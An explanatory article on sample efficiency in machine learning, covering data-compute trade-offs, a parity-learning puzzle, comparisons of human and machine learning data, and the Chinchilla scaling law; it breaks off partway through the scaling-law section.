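# Sample Efficiency in Machine Learning and the Contests That Limit Data or Computation

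## What sample efficiency means and how computation can replace data

Sample efficiency measures how well a machine learning system performs after training on a given number of examples, or how few examples it needs to reach a given level of performance. Many researchers call it data efficiency. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn to do tasks from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its most familiar products are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models train on far more text than any person reads in a lifetime, and whether better methods could work with much less is one of the field's central open problems.

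Progress in sample efficiency is hard to measure because data and computation can, within limits, replace each other. A higher score may come from a method that learns more from each example or just from more computation. Several public contests try to separate these two causes by capping the data, the computation or both.

### Learners, examples and learning curves

A learner is any procedure that takes in examples and produces a rule for handling new cases. In the simplest setting, an example pairs an input with the correct answer, or label, such as a photograph with the word "cat". Most learners today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the network's answers on the examples. The number of parameters is the model's size.

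The loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is. In a yes-or-no task, it can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The goal is a low risk, which *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) defines as the average loss over all the cases the learner may meet, weighted by how often each occurs. Nobody has the full distribution of cases needed to compute the risk, so researchers estimate it by held-out testing, which means setting aside some examples before training and measuring the average loss on them afterwards. Often they hold out two sets, one for making choices during development and one for the final score, because a set that has guided many choices is no longer fully unseen. The average loss on the first set is called the validation loss, and lower is better.

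Without held-out examples, a learner could get a perfect score by memorising. Overfitting is a milder form of the same failure, in which the learner fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Techniques that discourage overfitting are called regularization. One example is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

A learning curve shows how a learner's performance changes with the number of training examples, for instance after 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Sample efficiency is a property of this curve. Two learners can be compared by their scores after the same number of examples, or by how many examples each needs to reach the same score. The second comparison gives the data-efficiency multiple. If a standard method needs a billion words to reach a loss that a new method reaches with 100 million, the new method's multiple is 10×. This figure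 holds only for that reference method and that level of loss, because curves can cross. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that no universal model fits all learning curves. Many follow a power law or an exponential, but in a few cases performance gets worse with more training data.

A fast-rising curve may also reflect an easy task rather than a good learner. In Novikov's simplest model, a learner memorises situations one at a time and never generalises. If there are K equally common situations, the share it can handle after t examples is 1 − (1 − 1/K)^t. With K = 100, that is 63% after 100 examples and 95% after 300. In an environment with a long tail of rare situations, the same learner's progress follows a slow power law instead. Comparisons of sample efficiency therefore mean little unless the learners face the same data.

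### The three points at which a language model uses examples

A language model is trained on text cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its basic task is to predict the next token from the ones before it, so plain text needs no separate labels. One full pass over the training text is an epoch. Training compute is the total arithmetic done in training, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs) or in hours on named hardware. It grows with the size of the model and the number of tokens processed, including repeats. For models of the same size, ten epochs over 100 million tokens take as much arithmetic as one epoch over a billion, but the first model has had a tenth of the data, since sample efficiency counts only distinct tokens.

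Pre-training comes first and takes most of the compute. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as picking up grammar, meaning and broad knowledge at this stage from massive amounts of text. Fine-tuning then adapts the model's parameters to particular tasks or a style of conversation by training it further on a comparatively small, curated set of examples. Finally, the finished model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives it, with no change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning.

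In-context learning uses far fewer labelled examples than fine-tuning. It became famous with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, whereas a prompt for GPT-3 held between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example in the prompt and 71.2% with as many as would fit.

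Yet the same paper lists "poor sample efficiency during pre-training" among the limitations that GPT-3 shared with other language models. GPT-3 needed few examples in its prompt, but it had already trained on a huge amount of text. Brown and colleagues were also unsure how much of its performance on prompts came from learning. A model that gets a few English sentences with their French translations may only be recognising a task it met many times in pre-training, while using a made-up word that the prompt defines is more likely to require learning something new. Any claim that a model "learned from five examples" therefore needs qualifying, because the model also had a prior, which is whatever a learner assumes or knows before it gets the examples for a task. That prior can itself be the product of billions of earlier examples.

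### One rule, 51 examples or 110

The trade between data and computation is easiest to follow in a puzzle small enough to solve exactly. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes such a puzzle as a light bulb and a panel of switches. Suppose there are 100 switches. Flipping any of ten of them toggles the bulb, and the other 90 do nothing. The state of the bulb therefore depends only on the parity of the ten, meaning whether an odd or even number of them are up. The learner knows all this except which ten switches matter. Each example is a random setting of all 100 switches together with the state of the bulb.

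There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten switches from 100. A wrong choice gives a different prediction from the true rule exactly when an odd number of the switches in only one of the two sets are up. This happens with probability 1/2 in a random setting, so any given wrong choice matches all of m random examples with probability 1/2^m.

Since 2^44 is 17.6 trillion, 44 examples leave about one wrong choice on average. Seven more examples cut that by a factor of 128, so with 51 examples the chance that any wrong choice survives is below 0.8%, and a learner that tests all 17.3 trillion possibilities will almost certainly find the right one. No method could do much better, because the bulb gives one bit per example and picking one possibility out of 17.3 trillion takes about 44 bits. That number is the base-2 logarithm of the number of subsets, which *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*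 (2022) gives as the statistical limit of the problem.

At a billion subsets a second, the search takes just under five hours. With 20 switches out of 200, the learner needs 98 examples, less than twice as many, but the same computer would need about 51 billion years for the search.

Linear algebra avoids this difficulty. Give each switch an unknown that is 1 if the switch matters and 0 if it does not. Each example then gives an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The unknowns of the switches that are up must add up to 1 if the bulb is on and 0 if it is off. Gaussian elimination solves the system by adding equations together until each unknown stands alone. For 110 equations in 100 unknowns, it takes at most 100 × 109 × 101 bit operations, or about 1.1 million, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

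Solving for 100 unknowns takes at least 100 equations, and using 110 examples allows for random equations that repeat what earlier ones already implied. If two different solutions both fit, the switches on which they differ form a non-empty set that no example detected. There are fewer than 2^100 such sets, and each goes undetected by m random examples with probability 1/2^m, so the chance of an ambiguous answer is below 1/2^(m − 100). With 110 examples, that is less than one in a thousand. *A Simple Proof for the Existence of "Good" Pairs of Nested Lattices* (2012) gives the same bound in general form.

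Both numbers come from the same argument applied to different lists of possibilities. The search considers only sets of ten switches. Elimination considers all 2^100 sets of any size, because it cannot use the hint that only ten switches matter. Given just 51 examples, it quickly returns a family of about 563 trillion solutions that fit the data perfectly. Almost certainly only one of them has exactly ten switches, and elimination cannot pick it out. Klivans and Servedio note in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* that the solution elimination finds can involve as many switches as there are examples, however few matter, so the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the total number of switches. Here the hint saves more than 50 examples, but only for a learner that can do the computation needed to use it.

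Some methods fall between these extremes. Any set of ten splits into two sets of five, and there are only about 75 million sets of five. A program can compute the parity of each on all 51 examples, store the results, and look for two entries that add up to the observed states of the bulb. That replaces 17.3 trillion tests with a large table and about 75 million look-ups. Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and Rajgopal (2015), in *On learning k-parities with and without noise*, credit a method with this running time to the computer scientist Daniel Spielman and describe it as the fastest then known for so few examples. In 2015 it was an open question whether any algorithm could be both fast and near the statistical limit for panels of every size. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (September 2026) still lists a version of the question as an open problem.

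Neural networks face the same trade between data and computation as exact solvers. They learn from signals averaged over many examples, which rules out methods like elimination. For learners of this kind, Edelman and colleagues proved a lower bound on the product of the number of parameters, the number of training steps and, roughly, the number of examples. Unless this product exceeds half the number of possible subsets, the training run will miss some ten-switch rule. For the panel above, the threshold is 8.7 trillion, or a hundredth as much if one success in a hundred runs is enough. The proof allows for worst-case errors in the training signal, so real networks may do better.

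The trade between computation and data also appeared in their experiments. They trained small two-layer networks 50 times at each combination of network width and number of examples, and wider networks succeeded with fewer examples. Their explanation is that each artificial neuron starts with random connections, a few happen to start close to the right switches, and a wide network has more of these well-placed neurons. In effect, a larger model runs the search in parallel. On 16 real classification tasks with data in tables, wide networks that started with sparse connections also improved, and sometimes beat random forests, an older method that combines many decision trees.

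### The limiting case

Solomonoff induction, named after the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, is the theoretical extreme of using computation in place of data. In Solomonoff (1964), *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, the probability of a sequence of symbols depends on the lengths of the programs that produce it. The learner treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the source of its data. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, which favours simple explanations without excluding complicated ones. The learner discards programs that conflict with the data and predicts with the rest.

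The learner needs very little data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that, over a sequence of any length, the total deviation of the predictions from the true probabilities is at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true source. For the switch panel, K is the 44 bits needed to name ten switches out of 100, plus a fixed overhead for the instruction to report their parity. So the learner gets close to the statistical limit without being told that the rule is a parity.

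Solomonoff prediction cannot be computed exactly. It sums over infinitely many programs, and although a computer can approach the answer from below, it can never tell how close it has come. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes a subtler problem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived enough language, ten zeros followed by endless ones is simpler than endless zeros. Different languages eventually lead to the same predictions given enough data, but that helps little when data is scarce. Neth also argues that computable approximations need not agree even in the long run. With few examples, predictions depend heavily on the prior, and no neutral prior is available.

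### Why a better score is hard to read

A score depends on the algorithm, the data and the compute together. One learner identified the ten switches from 51 examples and another needed 110, but the first did millions of times as much arithmetic, so the example counts alone don't show which learner is better.

Tuning also involves hidden computation. Every learner has hyperparameters, settings that people choose before training, such as the size of each update step or the strength of regularization. Finding good ones means training the model repeatedly. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, showed how much this can distort a comparison. They compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with two designs from 2016 that had outperformed it in published results: the recurrent highway network and a design found by automated search.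 They gave each design the same parameter limits and used the same automatic tuner until its results seemed to stop improving, which took about 1,500 trials in one case.

The score was perplexity, a form of the loss. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely next words. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the best published LSTM of comparable size had scored 69.0, against 65.4 for the highway network and 64.0 for the automated design. After equal tuning, with 24 million parameters each, the LSTM reached 58.3, the automated design 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. Melis and colleagues considered differences above about 1.0 reliable, so the LSTM's move from last place to first was a real change. The LSTM also did best on a second collection of text and tied with the highway network on a third. Its score on the Penn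 Treebank had improved by more than ten points. Much of the apparent progress in architecture had come from comparing new designs with an untuned baseline.

Measures of compute also have limits. A 2020 analysis by OpenAI counted the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. By 2019, matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less compute. All these networks learned from the same set of labelled photographs, so the gain was in compute and doesn't show whether networks had become better at learning from fewer photographs. The analysis also counted only the final training run, not the compute used for development and search.

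Measured efficiency gains also depend on the choice of reference model. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the progress in language-model algorithms between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers (the design behind today's language models) and a new balance between model size and amount of text. Such a gain can look unbounded against one reference model and vanish against another. The data-efficiency multiple has the same weakness because it is also a ratio to a reference.

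A contest can deal with some of this by fixing the data, the compute or both in advance. If the rules fix neither, a better score may come from a better algorithm, more data or more compute, and you can't tell which from the score. If they fix only compute, a gain means more learning per operation, which an entrant may well achieve by using more data. If they fix only data, a gain means getting more out of each example, although some of it may come from repetition or search, as with the 17.3 trillion subsets. If they fix both, a gain has to come from the method or from the knowledge and tuning the entrants brought with them.

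## How much data people and machines need

The usual argument that today's methods are inefficient is that people learn to talk, drive and play new games from far fewer examples than machines do. This comparison is hard to interpret because people bring to every task a prior shaped by both evolution and childhood.

### Words, hours and miles

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, compares how much language a person takes in by age 18 with how much a language model trains on. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words in 18 years, close to his total of 200 million tokens. He estimates that the strongest language models train on somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion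 tokens and 500,000 at 100 trillion, and it reaches the factor of a million that Patel mentions at 200 trillion.

Published figures point to the lower part of that range. Samuel Knoche's essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in mid-2026, lists the amount of text used to train several models with downloadable parameters: about 15 trillion tokens each for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Those amounts are 74,000 to 200,000 times Patel's figure for a person.

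Patel's human figure may be too high, which would make the gap larger. Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour implies almost 12 million words a year, but Knoche cites a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues that found adults speak a few million words a year around children under four. *The BabyLM Challenge*, in The Transmitter, describes BabyLM, a contest that gives entrants at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by 13. Knoche also uses 100 million and calls the gap "roughly four orders of magnitude" (a factor of 10,000), but ten trillion divided by 100 million is already 100,000, or five orders of magnitude.

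Toddlers need even less data. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, told MIT Technology Review in August 2026 that they start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words. If you train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, on 30 million words, he said, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). This is a better comparison than dividing one learner's total by the other's, because both learners get the same number of words.

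A study in *Science* in November 2026 complicates Frank's remark. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) described it for Russian readers. A team led by Uri Hasson of Princeton University used recordings of the speech around eight children during their first thousand days. The team trained a separate model on each child's recordings alone, with no built-in knowledge of language. One part of each model cut the sound into 20-millisecond pieces, and another learned to predict the next piece. The models went through the days in order and repeated each day's recordings at its end, to imitate what sleep does for memory. After about one simulated year, the models could tell the sounds of English apart. They then built up vocabularies of several thousand words at almost the same pace as real children.

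Models that got only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words, as did models that got plenty of speech during the day but skipped the nightly repetition. How much a model learned from the same recordings therefore depended heavily on how it went over them. However, learning words is a smaller achievement than talking in sentences, and eight children is a small group.

Driving is another popular comparison. Patel says a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that even with 16 years of everyday experience of the physical world added, this is three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. His estimate fits Tesla better than Waymo. Knoche gives about 200 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 10 billion for Tesla customers using the company's supervised system. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, those are 6.7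 million and 333 million hours. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so Waymo's total is about 70 times a teenager's waking life and Tesla's about 3,600 times. These totals don't measure how much data the systems needed to learn, because fleets keep adding miles long after their cars can drive, and both companies also train their systems in simulation.

The ratio of machine to human experience is also very large in games that programs can play against themselves. Knoche estimates that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then from 13,300 years of self-play before it reached Grandmaster, the top league. A person can become competitive in well under a year. Most of AlphaStar's experience, however, required only computation.

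Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks models and people differ in more than the amount of data they need. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they carry less over from their training to new situations. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and probably has the better career. He said that 15-year-olds have seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and know much less, but know it more deeply and avoid mistakes that models make. These were impressions, and he gave no measurements to support them.

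### What evolution could have supplied

One reply is that people do have a vast amount of training data, which their ancestors collected. Sutskever accepts this for vision, hearing and movement. He recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. He doesn't accept it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that if people learn these skills quickly and reliably, they "might have just better machine learning, period".

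That argument rules out an evolved talent for programming, but a person who learns to program has already spent many years learning about objects, causes, instructions and other people's intentions, and some of that may transfer. Fast learning of a new skill can come from a better learning procedure or from better prior knowledge, and we can't determine which from how recently people invented the skill.

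Patel answers the evolution argument by saying that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of the largest models take up terabytes. The genome actually fits into about 0.75 gigabytes, because human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs and each takes two bits to specify one of four letters. According to Knoche, the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so there is only about one bit of DNA for every 25,000 synapses, even if the whole genome described the brain.

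So evolution can't have stored anything like a trained model's parameters in our DNA, but it may have stored something short and useful. In the switch puzzle, the hint that only ten switches matter fits in one sentence and more than halved the number of examples needed. Patel suspects that evolution found similarly short information, such as good hyperparameters and a good loss function for the brain to learn by. He credits the emphasis on loss functions to Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast.

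Sutskever suspects that emotions help people learn from less data by acting as a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going that lets a learner correct itself before the final result comes in. He described a man who lost all emotion through brain damage and could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. Sutskever said teenage drivers have a value function because they sense immediately how badly they are driving.

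Knoche agrees that "evolution" does not answer the question by itself, since whatever evolution contributed has to fit into the genome and do a specific job. He thinks inborn rewards such as curiosity are part of the answer. Machines would need a substitute, and he expects some of the search for one to take a lot of computation, because natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to find ours.

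### Sight, hearing and people who lack them

Counting only words leaves out nearly everything a child takes in. In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated that a four-year-old has received about 1.15 petabytes of data through the optic nerves, 57 times the 20 terabytes of text he estimated for training a language model.

Knoche thinks that estimate is too high. LeCun had assumed that each nerve fibre carries 10 bytes a second, but measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene. Correcting for both, Knoche gets about 300 terabytes by the age of 12. Forty trillion tokens of text, at about four bits of information each, come to 20 terabytes, so the child still receives 15 times as much. Knoche didn't correct for repetition over longer periods, such as years of looking at the same rooms.

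Patel converts sensory input into tokens differently and estimates that people receive only tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, which would mean models get 100 to 10,000 times more data than people. His estimate and Knoche's differ by a factor of thousands because there is no agreed way to convert an hour of seeing into tokens.

Evidence from blind and deaf people avoids that problem. Patel observes that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the brain and AI safety, made a similar point in reply to Knoche's essay. By his rough recollection, sight accounts for more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain. Yet people blind from birth, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as others except at tasks that need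 a missing sense.

By those numbers, a child blind from birth gets less than 3 terabytes by age 12, about a seventh of the information in the text corpus. If the amount of data explained human learning, losing 99% of it should impair learning far more than it does. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts what sighted people see should also count the images in a model's training data.

Patel's claim needs one correction. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, though their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal. Missing input does seem to weaken the skills that depend on it directly.

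### A video game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much of people's speed comes from what they already know. They built a small game in which the player climbs ladders and jumps between platforms to fetch a key and take it to a door. Touching a spike or a pink monster sends the player back to the start. The researchers then redrew the game in several ways that hid familiar cues, so that players could rely less on prior knowledge, but left the layout, the rules and the shortest route unchanged.

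For each version they recruited 120 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The players knew which keys to press but not what the goal was. Each played one version once, with a limit of 30 minutes. These were the averages:

| What the players saw | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
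| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters and spikes for the key | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks for objects, hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

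Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell which things were objects than when they could see the objects but not what they were. Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions matter more than specific ones. Players benefit from knowing that keys open doors, but they benefit more from expecting that anything that stands out is worth a visit and that things that look alike behave alike. The researchers also note that infants acquire these assumptions in roughly the order of their importance in the game, starting with a basic notion of objects at about two months.

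Players also used what they knew about keys and doors to decide where to go first. In the original game nearly everyone went for the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 did when both were plain blocks. With every cue hidden, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, since the people who quit were likely the slower ones.

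To check whether the redrawn versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues tested a program that had no such knowledge. It used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, with an extra reward for curiosity. It did about equally well when the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces were masked, but took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute the slowdown to its convolutional network, a design that has the assumption of visual similarity built in.

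This control is weaker than the experiment with people. The main game was too hard for the program, so it played a smaller one. The averages cover only the five runs that succeeded at each version, so a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

The study also gives a rough estimate of how much this knowledge helps. In the smaller game with its normal graphics, people needed about 3,000 actions and the program about 4 million, a gap of about 1,300 times. Unfamiliar graphics roughly doubled the number of actions people needed but did not change the number the program needed. Hiding every cue in the main game made people 11 times slower. If the same slowdown applied to the smaller game, the gap would shrink to about 120 times. By this estimate, the visual cues account for one of the gap's three orders of magnitude.

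The true share of prior knowledge is probably larger, because no version removed all of it. Knoche points out that even in the hardest version, the players still had their sense of space, control over their movements and ideas about cause and effect.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues drew a robot and a princess and hid rewards in the empty space around them. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

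### An agent with human assumptions

If prior knowledge explains much of the gap, a machine with the same knowledge should learn about as fast as a person. "Humans are intelligent from the start," the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, while AI systems can start out "very dumb". He and his colleagues tested the idea in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula et al., 2021). They built an agent called EMPA (Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent) and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games.

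EMPA is built on the assumption that a game consists of objects of different kinds. Some move by themselves, and some chase or flee. When two objects touch, there is a definite effect, such as one pushing, destroying or picking up the other. The player wins or loses when the number of some kind of object drops to zero. Within these limits, EMPA considers every possible set of rules, written in a small language for describing games, and keeps the rules that best explain its observations. It plans how to touch objects whose effects it hasn't yet learned. It also uses its best current rules to simulate moves before making them.

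With ten kinds of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10^37 descriptions of games. Picking one takes only about 125 bits, so a learner can find the right one from few observations, as in the switch puzzle.

Tsividis and colleagues scored each player's efficiency on a game by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per action. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score, above or below, on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on about two-thirds of them. Double DQN, a standard reinforcement learning program that starts with no such assumptions, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear the way to a key, EMPA and the typical person finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN needed 250,000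 steps for two levels and hadn't solved the rest after a million.

Everyone saw the objects as plain coloured blocks, so they couldn't use their knowledge of what keys and monsters look like. They still learned within minutes, which again suggests that general assumptions about objects and goals explain most of people's fast learning. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with mostly random moves, EMPA failed badly on many games.

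EMPA had large advantages. It received a list of the objects and their positions, while people had to work these out from the screen. The games were also written in the same language that EMPA used for its guesses, so the true rules were always among those it could guess. Tsividis and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach would work as well where the world fits the agent's assumptions less closely. They also say Double DQN is not a fair comparison, because its designers never meant it to learn within a thousand actions.

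The result shows that ordinary statistical inference can learn these games at human speed once someone has supplied the right assumptions. Designers of general learning systems still need to know how a machine could acquire those assumptions by itself, which the study doesn't show. Readers of Knoche's essay disagreed about the study's implications. One took it as evidence that human efficiency comes mostly from people's priors. Another replied that it is irrelevant to the gap between people and deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, because EMPA isn't a deep learning system.

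### The cost of one more skill

An adult who learns something new has decades of experience, so a fair comparison would be with a pre-trained model. Knoche argues that such models often learn about as quickly as people. They can pick up a new notation from a single example in the prompt and use unfamiliar software after reading its documentation once. He compares this with a child who hears the word "zebra" and attaches it to a concept they already have. In his view, sample efficiency has no clear meaning until you specify the prior, since the same network can look very inefficient when trained from scratch and excellent after pre-training.

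Unlike a person, a model that learns from its prompt loses what it learned once the text leaves the prompt, because its parameters stay the same. Knoche himself lists continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use, among the abilities that current systems lack.

Lasting improvements require more training, and Patel thinks machines still compare badly with people here. He writes that an educated person doesn't need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language, but a pre-trained model does. He infers this from the market for training data, where AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to produce worked examples and grading rules. These experts include specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while reinforcement learning has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of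 times. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Scaling hypothesis 2* makes the same argument and estimates the whole gap at three to six orders of magnitude.

This is the strongest of Patel's replies, because neither evolution nor childhood can explain why a model that has already read trillions of words needs so much help with the next skill. His evidence is indirect, though, because job advertisements show what companies buy, and a company that wants reliable work across a whole profession may buy far more examples than a model needs to match one competent beginner. Learning curves for a single new skill, with people and a pre-trained model starting from comparable knowledge, would be stronger evidence. The repeated attempts also mostly add computation, since the number of distinct tasks stays the same. Patel accepts that the inefficiency need not stop companies from making money, because one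 model can apply what it learned across billions of conversations.

People also choose what to learn next, unlike models in pre-training. In principle, this can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose a learner must find a hidden point on a line and can ask whether it lies to the left or right of any position. Asking about the middle of the remaining stretch halves it each time, so 20 questions narrow it to a millionth of the line, while 20 questions about random positions leave about a tenth. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* grants that active learning of this kind could account for the entire gap. But what children choose to look at doesn't seem especially informative.

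### Knoche and Byrnes

Knoche concludes that most of the gap disappears when the comparison is fair. Unfair comparisons set pre-trained people against untrained networks, and children who see and hear against models that only read. Developers have also had little reason to save data while text was easy to get. Knoche thinks familiar methods will close most of the remaining gap, especially world models, learned simulators where an agent can practise without real experience. Because these methods usually improve sample efficiency by using more computation, he rejects Byrnes's guess that human-level AI could run, and even train, on a single gaming graphics card. He estimates that training would need at least 1,000 times as much computation.

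Byrnes replied that sample efficiency was never his main reason for that guess, which rests mostly on estimates of how much computation the brain does. He agreed that it makes no sense to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with Waymo's data, because the teenager also has a lifetime of experience. To remove this objection, he proposed a test in which any existing general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He argued that no known algorithm would then drive like a person. If one could, he said, somebody would already have used it, since that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

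Knoche replied that his remark about driving was aimed at a more naive version of the argument. He conceded that a few ideas are still missing, especially for world models that transfer to new situations, but disagreed that the 18-year route would be easier. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. He gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system, with over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's hardware, could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving.

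The size of the car's computer explains why no company sells such a system, but not why no laboratory has demonstrated one in a data centre, where memory is less of a constraint. The lack of a demonstration doesn't prove Byrnes right either, because training one would be expensive and it would have no obvious buyer. Two years of driving is also about 11,700 waking hours, far more than the 30 Byrnes allows.

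They also disagree about which data to count. Developers can raise sample efficiency by repeating the same text or by letting an agent practise inside its own world model, and Knoche treats such methods as evidence that the gap can close. Byrnes considers them useful when real data is scarce but mostly irrelevant to a comparison with people. A person who replays a chess game in his head isn't attending to the outside world, so mental practice replaces new input instead of adding to it. If AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, could have learned the rules from 100 real games and played the other 39,999,900 "in its head", Byrnes would still count all 40 million.

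Knoche also corrected his description of Byrnes's position. He had written that Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, who takes the same gap as a sign that human-level AI is far off, reach nearly opposite conclusions. After Byrnes objected that the two views are compatible, Knoche rewrote the sentence to say that both think current algorithms lack something fundamental but draw opposite conclusions about risk and timing.

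Byrnes also grants that it is coherent to see brains as language models with 100 trillion parameters, whose size would explain both their efficiency and why machines haven't matched them. He still thinks this view is wrong, because brains learn continually, plan with models of the world and have circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers. Patel doubts it because he calculates that even an unlimited number of parameters would cut the data a model needs only about tenfold.

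## What larger models can and cannot make up for

Patel estimates that unlimited parameters would cut a model's data needs only about tenfold. The estimate rests on a formula that AI developers use to plan training. Only cost limits the data and compute available to the companies that build the strongest language models, so for each new model they use the formula to decide how to split a budget between parameters and text. They can also use it to estimate how much less text a larger model would need.

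### The Chinchilla law

In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The team then fitted a formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the team fitted to its measurements. Formulas that relate loss to parameters, data or compute are called scaling laws. This one is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in line with its findings.

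E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. It is above zero because nobody can know for certain which word comes next. A/N^α is the penalty for having too few parameters to capture all the patterns in language, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on too little text. The exponents determine how fast the penalties shrink. With the team's published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by 21%, and doubling the text cuts the data penalty by 18%. Halving the data penalty takes 12 times as much text.

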